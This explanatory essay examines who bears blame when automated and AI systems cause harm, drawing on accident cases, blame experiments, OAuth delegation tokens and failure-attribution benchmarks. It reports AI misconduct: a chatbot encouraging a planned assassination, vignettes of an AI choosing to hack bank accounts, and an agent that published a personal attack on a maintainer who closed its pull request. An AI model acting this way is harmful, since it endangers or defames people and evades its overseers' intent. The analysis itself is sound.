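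Krook finds both causes of a responsibility gap in AI agents. Users, developers and deployers lack complete control over what the agent does, and several parties and components can shape its behaviour. These may include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own output, the tools it uses and the other agents it works with.

He develops three scenarios. In one, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents recruit people to carry out parts of it. Despite the long chain, the user is plainly responsible because he intended the crime. In another, the user is anonymous and his intent is unknown. This is a problem of evidence, because if he meant the crime to happen, a responsible person exists even if investigators never identify him. In the remaining scenario, which is the hard one, a user gives the agent a lawful goal, and the agent goes beyond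 its instructions and commits a crime.

Suppose the kettle company tells its agent to recover goods that customers have not paid for. The agent misreads an account and hires a courier to collect a kettle from the porch of a customer who paid in full. The courier believes the customer has agreed to this. Theft generally requires dishonest intent, which neither the courier nor anyone at the company had, so it is possible that no one committed theft.

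Krook argues that neither the developer nor the user can be responsible, because they cannot predict what the agent will do. But people can be morally responsible for harm they could not predict exactly if they could foresee the risk, as the epileptic driver illustrates. A company that lets software read accounts and send strangers to people's homes can foresee that one of those strangers will eventually go to the wrong house. Krook's proposals for legal reform seem to allow for this, since they would make users strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for risks that are common knowledge.

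Krook discusses a real case in which responsibility was missing for one role but not for another. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot encouraged him. Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. On Krook's reading of English law, a human friend could have become an accessory to the crime by saying a few approving words. The chatbot could not be an accessory, and the judge did not consider whether the company behind it was liable. Chail was still responsible for his own actions, but nobody answered for the encouragement.

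## How blame falls on the nearest person

When nobody seems to be at fault for an accident, people often still blame someone, usually the person closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this person after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator instead protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

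Suppose the kettle company appoints a clerk to supervise its refund agent. The agent decides almost every claim, but the clerk's job description makes her responsible for refunds. She learns of a problem only when the agent refers a case to her, and its summary may leave out the detail that would have made her suspicious. When a large fraud gets through, an investigator finds her name next to the approval and writes "human error" in the report. She may well have made a mistake, but the report doesn't mention the engineer who designed the summary or the operations director who decided that one clerk could supervise 20,000 refunds a month.

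Elish's cases go through the same four stages. Automation takes over most of the control, a person formally stays in charge, information reaches that person late or in a misleading form, and after the accident, inquiries and news reports concentrate on the person's mistakes. This can happen without anyone planning it. Elish describes where the blame goes when responsibility goes missing, not why it goes missing, so her subject differs from the responsibility gap. Her evidence concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, though she expects those perceptions to influence official reports and the law.

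### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down, three months after it began commercial operation. Its designers had automated the safety systems and given the operators a limited supervisory role.

At about four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, and backup systems started. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed, and cooling water drained out through it. Some of the backup water was also blocked, because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier and nobody in the control room had noticed.

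The operators had no instrument that directly showed how much cooling water was left, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. With many alarms sounding at once, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

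On 11 April the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that human error was the main cause of the accident. An Associated Press story about the nuclear regulator's report began with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end. The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

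Elish points to decisions that those accounts played down. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to repair the pipe. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. In a documentary 20 years later, a journalist still said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. That may be correct as a statement about causes, but the plant would also have been safe if the relief valve had closed, and an accurate water gauge would probably have kept the operators from intervening.

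### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, in which the pilots' controls send commands to computers that move the wings' control surfaces. In the usual mode, called Normal Law, the computers override any command that would make the aircraft stall. If a sensor fails, the aircraft can switch to Alternate Law, which gives the pilots more direct control but removes that protection.

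During the flight, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without airspeed readings, so it handed control to the two junior pilots in the cockpit, and the aircraft switched to Alternate Law. One of them pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and the aircraft began to stall. His colleague tried to push the nose down, which is the remedy for a stall, but the aircraft accepts commands from only one pilot at a time. Neither pilot could feel the other's movements through his own stick, and for a while one was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

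The stall warning then misled them. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air should have been about 3 degrees, but it reached 41. The computer treated such an extreme reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

France's air accident investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

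According to Elish, two sets of rules helped to direct blame at the pilots. The first is US aviation law, which makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of an aircraft. American courts have upheld that rule as autopilots have taken over more of the flying. The second is certification, under which an autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When an accident begins with the handover, the autopilot is therefore considered to have worked correctly, and the failure is attributed to the pilot.

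Pilots are badly placed to take over suddenly. Research on human factors, which studies how people work with machines, has found that people pay less attention as automation increases and that skills they rarely use decline. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbus aircraft. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer, but she objects to designers relying on people in emergencies after building systems that leave them out of practice.

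### When the machine gets the blame

Sometimes the machine or its manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver radiation while its screen indicated that it had not. The *New York Times* attributed the harm to a "Computer Mistake", and patients and their families sued the manufacturer.

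Elish gives several reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The fault came to light slowly, so investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the press covered the story. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, except from patients who complained of pain. The Therac-25 had also plainly failed to do what its makers intended. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, a part had failed, but the automation largely responded to the failure as designed.

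People who work with software are therefore less protected from blame when it works as designed than when it has an obvious defect. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, stress that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components interact. They conclude that an investigation should cover the whole organisation, including its incentives and whether its staff tend to report or hide bad news. This advice suits AI agents, because if a persuasive message leads the refund agent to pay a false claim, an engineer may find no fault in the code, while the clerk's approval is easy to identify.

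### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. News sites and television channels repeatedly showed a video of the driver looking down towards her lap until just before the impact. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

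Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found problems with the car, and Elish draws on the preliminary report they published two months later. Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a modified Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The Volvo system would probably have stopped the car in time.

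In its final report, from November 2019, the board gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation tends to produce, and it attributed these failings to the company's safety culture. It also named Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

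Only the driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of her death. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

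The software drove the car, and the person behind the wheel was supposed to correct it. Other people had accepted the remaining risk with the Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched off and only one person in the car. The board's report covers those decisions at length, but nobody was criminally charged for them.

### When the operator was careless

One objection to Elish is that operators sometimes deserve the blame. She accepts that the workers' mistakes at Three Mile Island caused and worsened the accident. The Uber driver is a harder case for Elish. Police concluded that the driver had been streaming a television programme, and the safety board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, who faced minutes of confusion and contradictory alarms, the Uber driver only had to watch the road, so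 it is doubtful that she had "little control" in the sense the term requires.

But her inattention was also predictable. Engineers had known for decades that people are poor at monitoring a machine that almost never requires intervention. Elish reports that Google changed the direction of its self-driving car programme because it could not reasonably solve this handover problem. Uber relied on a lone driver to do what the research suggested she would do badly, and removed a braking system that could have compensated for her lapse. Both she and the company were at fault.

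The Uber case therefore supports a weaker claim than the one about innocent operators. Prosecutors charged the driver over a death she could have prevented, but did not charge the company, which could have prevented it in several other ways. Whether that was unjust depends partly on the law. A prosecutor who cannot prove that a company committed a crime should not charge it, even if its decisions contributed more to the death than the driver's did.

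In 1974, Jerome Lederer, a specialist in aviation accidents, objected that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident occurred. He proposed separate categories for errors caused by the aircraft's design, errors due to ignorance, and deliberate departures from good practice. An investigator can draw a similar distinction by asking whether another competent person, with the same screen and the same workload, would probably have made the same mistake. Several of the errors on Flight 447 look like mistakes that another competent pilot would have made. A competent driver probably would not watch television at the wheel, but an investigator would still have to ask why the system needed a perfectly attentive driver.

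Elish's cases show how an operator can end up with the blame, but not how often this happens. She chose famous accidents, and each had so many causes that nobody can tell how much the automation affected the public's judgement. Experiments can isolate that effect by changing only one detail of a story.

### A teammate that is not a person

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies, with 1,801 participants, that tested whether people hold an employee more responsible when her teammate is an AI system. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank and made a harmful error, such as discriminating against applicants. An internal investigation blamed the team, but nothing in the story indicated which member had caused the error. The employee worked with an AI system in some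 versions and with a human colleague in others.

Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the employee was wholly responsible and 50 meant an equal split. Some imagined themselves as the employee, and others judged someone else.

| Study | Employee being judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
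| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601 people) | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The employee's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points higher in every comparison when the teammate was an AI. The seriousness of the harm made no significant difference. People who imagined themselves in the team took less responsibility than observers gave someone else, but they also took more when their teammate was an AI. The effect was smallest in Study 1, where participants with an AI teammate still gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility.

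Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy. People who think software can only work within limits others have set will look to the human for the decision that went wrong. In Study 2, the employee's share of responsibility rose by 12.2 points on average, and autonomy ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points. Other explanations did worse. Participants with an AI teammate did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth. They attributed less of a mind to the AI than to a human colleague, but this did not account for the shift in responsibility.

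The scale itself may have produced part of the effect. It did not include the bank's managers, so anyone who believed that software cannot be responsible for anything had to move the slider towards the human, even if they thought the managers were at fault. Answers varied much more in the AI versions, which suggests that participants disagreed about whether a machine could be responsible at all. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning that they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. All four studies used imaginary bank teams, and none measured how people would treat a real colleague. The researchers also did not vary autonomy directly, so the evidence for their explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

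### When the AI chose the method

The bank stories left open who had made the mistake, and people judge differently when they know. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money, and learned exactly what the AI and its user had each done. They rated the AI and the user on separate scales from 0 to 100, so a high rating for one did not force a low rating for the other.

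In their second experiment, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decided what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

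Participants blamed the user more when he ordered the crime, even though the AI carried it out. When he made an innocent request to make money and the AI chose to break the law, they blamed the AI more, but still gave the user a blame rating of about 50. The nearest person therefore does not necessarily take most of the blame, at least if everyone can see that he did not choose the harmful act.

This is consistent with the bank studies, which compared an AI teammate with a human one and kept the facts ambiguous. Carro and Lagnado also found that people judge a human more severely than an AI for the same act. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants gave the human hacker a causal rating above 80 for obeying an explicit order, compared with 62 for the AI in the same position. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is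 because a human has the autonomy to refuse.

Another experiment added the company that had developed the AI. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, and the user had left the system unsupervised. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. Compared with the earlier experiment, ratings of the AI hardly changed, but ratings of the user fell. Describing the developer's actions in an inquiry may therefore reduce the blame placed on the user.

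A further experiment is a reason for caution about that conclusion. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. With this description, the user's blame rating in the case where the AI chose the method was 28.2 rather than 49.7, although the story added no other person. Mentioning more parts may therefore be enough to reduce the user's blame. Both comparisons also used groups recruited for different experiments, and the participants who read about the developer were on average almost nine years older than those in the earlier study, so the differences could partly reflect who took part.

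### Where the AI's share goes

People may blame an AI system, but a court cannot make it pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the AI's share of the blame when people have to assign it to someone else. In their preregistered experiment, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, and each judged two of four accidental harms: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

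The jurors first learned how the law of negligence defines fault. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. After that, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

Most jurors never blamed the AI, though about 36% gave it some fault in at least one of their two cases. It was assigned some fault in 97 of the 389 usable judgements. Jurors blamed it much more often for the leaked manuscript and the data loss (nearly 40% of judgements in each) than for the kidnapping or the diet (16% and 10%). One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting business data without checking first, and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

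Three other jurors began with identical answers about the leaked manuscript and then redistributed the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Juror B scaled the other three shares up to 100%, keeping their proportions the same. Juror C added 15 points to the victim's share and 10 to the user's, and reduced the deployer's.

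Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame shifts to the victim or the user. How much leakage they find depends on how the jurors should have assigned blame. If the deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, Juror A is right, and Jurors B and C both gave answers that contain leakage. By that standard, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, or 73%. The blame shifted to the victim alone in 23 judgements, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17.

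If removing the AI should leave the others in proportion, Juror B's answer is neutral and only Juror C's contains leakage. By this standard the figure is 26 of 95 judgements, or 27%. (The researchers left out two judgements that had given the AI all the fault, because there was nothing to scale up.) The calculation is simple. An initial share s, after the removal of an AI share a, should become

100s / (100 − a)

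For Juror C's victim, that is 100 × 10 / 85, or about 11.8%. The juror assigned 25%, which is about 13 points more.

Each figure is the share of judgements in which the victim or the user received more blame than the standard allows, by any amount, not the share of the AI's blame that moved. The 27% is better evidence of a tendency to shift blame onto the people nearest the harm, because simple arithmetic cannot produce it. The 73% is how often those people lose out in practice if the law expects the deployer to answer for its system. A victim whose share rises from 10% to 12% could lose another $2,000 on a loss of $100,000, even though the juror was not biased against her.

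Some of the 27% may still be inconsistency. Every juror answered the second time without the AI, so no comparison group answered the same question twice. People often change their numbers a little when they repeat such a task, and the researchers counted any rise of more than 1 point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever was larger. They had also written the stories so that several victims were partly at fault. In the data-loss case, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups, and a juror might reasonably decide on reflection that he deserved a larger share. Real juries also deliberate together, while these jurors answered alone and online. When the researchers later explained how fault percentages would affect compensation, few jurors changed their answers enough to cross a legal threshold.

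### Responsibility from the inside

The mock jurors judged other people's accidents, but Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible overseers themselves feel when software limits what they can do. In their preregistered experiment, 274 participants watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each video the drone got into difficulty, an alarm sounded and six possible actions appeared on the screen. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

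A simulated AI system simplified the choice by greying out actions it classed as unsafe. One group could select any of the six actions, and the others could select only four, two or one. The AI left the correct action available in the first nine videos, but every action in the last video led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

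Participants with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than any other group, and felt that they had contributed less to it and understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Ratings of the AI system differed only between the groups with one and six actions, and ratings of its developer did not differ between groups. Participants in every group could have refused to choose, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

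The group with one action made better decisions than the others, but leaving two or four actions instead of six brought no significant improvement. In this task, the AI improved performance only when it left the overseer nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues question whether human oversight is worth requiring in such a case.

They interpret the results as showing that people feel responsible if they have a meaningful choice. The last video suggests that the mere appearance of choice can increase that feeling. Nobody could have saved the drone, so a participant with two options had no more power over the outcome than a participant with one, yet she felt more responsible. A company could exploit this by giving its overseers several buttons, none of which would help. An overseer in that position would be what Elish calls a crumple zone, and would also blame herself. Faas and colleagues warn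 against such pseudo-choices.

The participants were not trained drone operators, and the crash had no real consequences. The experiment also did not measure whether people who felt less responsible would work less carefully over weeks or months.

### Blamed without feeling responsible

The experiments produced opposite results, but in both, people seem to have based their judgement on how much freedom they thought the human had. Participants in the bank studies took more responsibility when they worked with an AI. The bank stories did not mention any restriction on the employee, so participants could imagine that they had been free to overrule the AI. The drone overseers with one option took less responsibility, and they had just spent ten videos discovering what they could not do.

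Observers and overseers can easily disagree about that freedom. Suppose the refund agent shows the clerk a single button marked "approve", and she presses it hundreds of times a day, soon out of habit. She knows that she decided nothing. Her manager later sees her name on the record, alongside an AI that everyone regards as a tool. If he judges as the participants in the bank studies did, he will assign her more of the responsibility for an error than if she had been working with a human colleague. Even if he concludes that the agent was at fault, he cannot discipline it, and some of its share of the blame may shift to her, as it did to the users in the mock jurors' cases.

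No experiment described here tested that whole sequence. The bank studies came closest, asking some people to judge themselves and others to judge a colleague in the same position. With an AI teammate, observers gave the colleague 64 points and participants gave themselves 56. A better test would restrict overseers as the drone experiment did, then ask observers to judge them with and without seeing the greyed-out options. If seeing the restriction reduced the blame, a company could protect its staff by recording the options they had as well as what they approved.

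The disagreement also weakens the argument that blame makes people careful. The clerk has little reason to expect blame for decisions she does not regard as hers, so the prospect of blame is unlikely to make her more careful. Punishing her after a fraud would not restore the missing buttons. The engineer who removed them and the director who approved the arrangement could do that, but an investigation that blames only the clerk gives them no reason to.

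## The actor: finding out which system did what

An investigator may blame the clerk for a refund she never saw because her name is in the log. Suppose the kettle company's engineers, in a hurry to get the refund agent running, give it the clerk's user name and password for the payment system. The agent sends refunds under her login, and the payment system records that login with the time and amount of each refund. Forty refunds in one minute at three in the morning would look odd, but nothing in the log would identify the agent.

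After a fraud, the investigator cannot tell the clerk's refunds from the agent's. The clerk cannot easily show that a refund was not hers, and a dishonest clerk could send money to a friend and blame the agent. If the company blocks the login to stop the agent, it also locks out the clerk.

### Impersonation and delegation

The agent can disappear from the log even when nobody shares a password. Many companies use OAuth, which lets one program use another on a person's behalf by presenting a token instead of the person's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard also known as RFC 8693, describes how a program can trade one token for another, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates the clerk has her rights, within any limits the token sets, and the payment system cannot distinguish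 it from her. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the payment system can identify it as acting for her.

The exchange has four steps.

1. The agent sends the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, a "subject token" that identifies the clerk.
2. It may add an "actor token" that identifies the agent.
3. The server checks whatever it has received and applies the company's policy.
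4. The server issues a new token for the payment system.

The actor token is optional, but without it delegation is impossible and the new token identifies only the clerk. The server's settings determine whether the new token identifies both the clerk and the agent, even when an actor token is supplied. A missing field or a default setting can therefore leave the agent out of the log without anyone intending to hide it.

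A delegation token for the refund agent might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss": "kettle-company-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "exp": 1791374400,
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the system that should receive the token, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The "sub" field names the subject, here the clerk, and the "act" field names the actor, here the agent. An impersonation token would lack the "act" field.

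Now suppose the refund agent passes the payment to a sub-agent, which exchanges the token for one of its own. Leaving out the issuer and the expiry time, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
  }
}
```

The order of the nested "act" fields is easy to misread. The outer field names the current actor (the payment agent), and the inner one names the agent before it. In a longer chain, the earliest agent is the most deeply nested.

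The standard treats earlier actors as information only, so when the payment system decides whether to allow a request, it must consider the clerk and the current actor and ignore earlier actors. If the company has suspended the refund agent after a fraud, the payment system must not refuse this token on the grounds that the refund agent appears in it. The authorisation server would have to refuse to issue the token instead.

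### What a token proves

If the token has a valid signature, the payment system can conclude that the company's server issued it and named the refund agent as acting for the clerk. The token does not prove that the refund agent presented it. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. If this is one of them, a thief who copied it would look like the refund agent.

Nor does the clerk's name in the "sub" field show that she asked for this refund or knew about it. The token contains no record of the refund either. Unless the payment system stores both names alongside the amount, its log may still show only the clerk. RFC 8693 also defines a "may_act" field, which names a party that is allowed to become the actor. An investigator should not read it as evidence that the party did anything. (What a token permits its holder to do is a matter for the Authoriser.)

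Another weakness of the label "refund-agent" is that the company chose it and can replace the model, instructions and tools behind it without changing the name. Logs from March and June may therefore show the same name for two systems that behave differently.

### Identifiers and unfinished standards

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that other parties can look up. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier can pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other aircraft of the same type. After a false refund, the kettle company would need to know both which copy of the agent paid it and which other copies run the same model with the same instructions.

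South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, focus on linking the agent to a person. They extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with credentials for the agent and for the delegation. A payment company could then check whom an unfamiliar agent was acting for. The reliability of this check depends on how well the issuer knows its users. If the issuer accepts anyone with an email address, the credential may identify an account but not the person behind it.

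In 2026, engineers were still working out common standards for such ideas. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify what kind of entity an actor is. In the first token above, for example, only the word "agent" in a label suggests that the actor is software. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain from one exchange to the next. An investigator therefore can't assume that a chain with two names had only two links. The paper proposes six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses and whether the recipient can verify it.

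Both documents are individual drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. McGuinness's draft expires on 1 November 2026 and the one by Prasad and colleagues on 17 December. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026 and asked for comments, so its work was also at an early stage. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* is a white paper, not a specification. A company that deploys agents across several suppliers still has to agree with each of them on what their logs will record.

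### Several agents and one wrong refund

Even perfect tokens wouldn't necessarily show an investigator where a mistake was made if several agents had worked on the refund. Suppose an intake agent summarises a customer's email, an order agent checks the purchase and a payment agent sends the money. The customer asks for $90 back and mentions that the shop has already replaced his kettle. The intake agent leaves the replacement out of its summary, the order agent finds the purchase but doesn't look for replacements, and the payment agent pays. The token correctly names the payment agent as the Actor, although that agent acted properly on the information it received.

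Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, offer a test for finding the mistake that mattered. Let τ be the sequence of steps the agents took, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the task failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the mistake that agent i made at step t with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too. This gives a new sequence, τ′. The mistake was a decisive error if

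Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Either a correct summary or a proper check of the order would have prevented the refund, so both mistakes were decisive. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error as the principal cause, which here is the intake agent's.

A single answer requires some such rule, but the rule does not show that the order agent contributed less. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both agents the maximum score of 1, because correcting either one would have been enough. The definition of a decisive mistake also favours early mistakes. Because it assumes all the later steps are corrected too, it can count an early slip as decisive even if a separate later mistake would have ruined the task anyway. The company may still prefer to repair the order agent, which could then catch bad summaries whatever their cause.

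The test covers only the agents, so it cannot identify an engineer who never gave the order agent access to the replacement records. It also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, whereas a company may run several at once.

### How well software finds the error

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems on questions from two existing tests of AI assistants. An algorithm had assembled most of the systems, and experienced developers had built one by hand. Three experts read the logs and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures. This took them about 84 hours, nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

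The researchers then asked language models to do the same job in three ways. A model could read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. For the hand-built system, the highest accuracy for naming the step was 8.77%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

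Naming the responsible agent is easier than finding the faulty step, partly because there are fewer possible answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that one agent may act many times in a log, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. An engineer who learned only that the intake agent was responsible would not know which of its twenty messages to examine. Zhang and colleagues and a newer benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also report a more lenient score that accepts any step within a fixed distance of the right one. That suits an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but neighbouring steps often belong to different agents, so an accepted step may belong to the wrong agent.

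The 2025 scores come from models that are now old, and methods have improved since. Zhu (2026) reports in *StepFinder* that a small system that generates no text is better at finding the step in Who&When than methods based on language models, and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that traces how a mistake spreads from step to step, and reports the best step scores on both parts of the benchmark. But across all the methods it compares, accuracy is still markedly lower for steps than for agents. On some of the longer logs, the new method is worse at naming the agent, possibly because it looks for particular patterns of failure and misses others.

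*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations, so it scores the models' answers against the views of several people instead of a single official label. A model did well by this standard when the researchers ran it several times with a setting that makes its answers vary. The argument fits the refund, where an answer naming both the intake agent and the order agent would be more useful than one naming only one of them. It also fits the doubts of the experts who labelled Who&When. The paper also found the models' reasoning sound, but that finding is weaker because another language model did the grading. For now, a company can use these tools to decide where a person should look first, but not to settle which agent caused a loss.

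### A refused contribution to matplotlib

A February 2026 case involving an agent on the open internet was simpler, with one account and a public log, but investigators still could not answer every question. Volunteers use the code-hosting site GitHub to maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An account named crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, proposed a small change to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the request on 11 February because the project had reserved the task for human contributors.

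In his series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the task was meant for beginners. He had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing it than he would have needed to make the change. The volunteers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It published the post on its own website as "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. In the comment, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder." It later posted an apology, but left the attack online and went on submitting code to other projects.

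*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) reports that the account had also sent a request to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, where contributors recognised the account a day later and warned the project's mailing list. The account name was useful as an identifier because it let people in a different project connect the two events, even though they did not know who or what was behind the name.

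### The agent's account and GitHub's log

The agent also published its own version of events, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), which lists what it did, including the commands it used to research Shambaugh, and gives its reasons. The agent said it had found "hypocrisy" because Shambaugh's 25% improvement had been added to the library and the agent's 36% improvement had not. It concluded that one should not accept discrimination quietly.

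An investigator can check the list of actions against GitHub's records, but has no similar way to check the agent's stated reasons. A language model explains its behaviour the way it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the context, so its explanation may leave out what caused the behaviour, such as a line in its instructions. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues more broadly that an agent's behaviour is not reliable evidence of the mental states it would indicate in a person. The argument is conceptual, with no new data, and does not depend on whether agents have inner lives.

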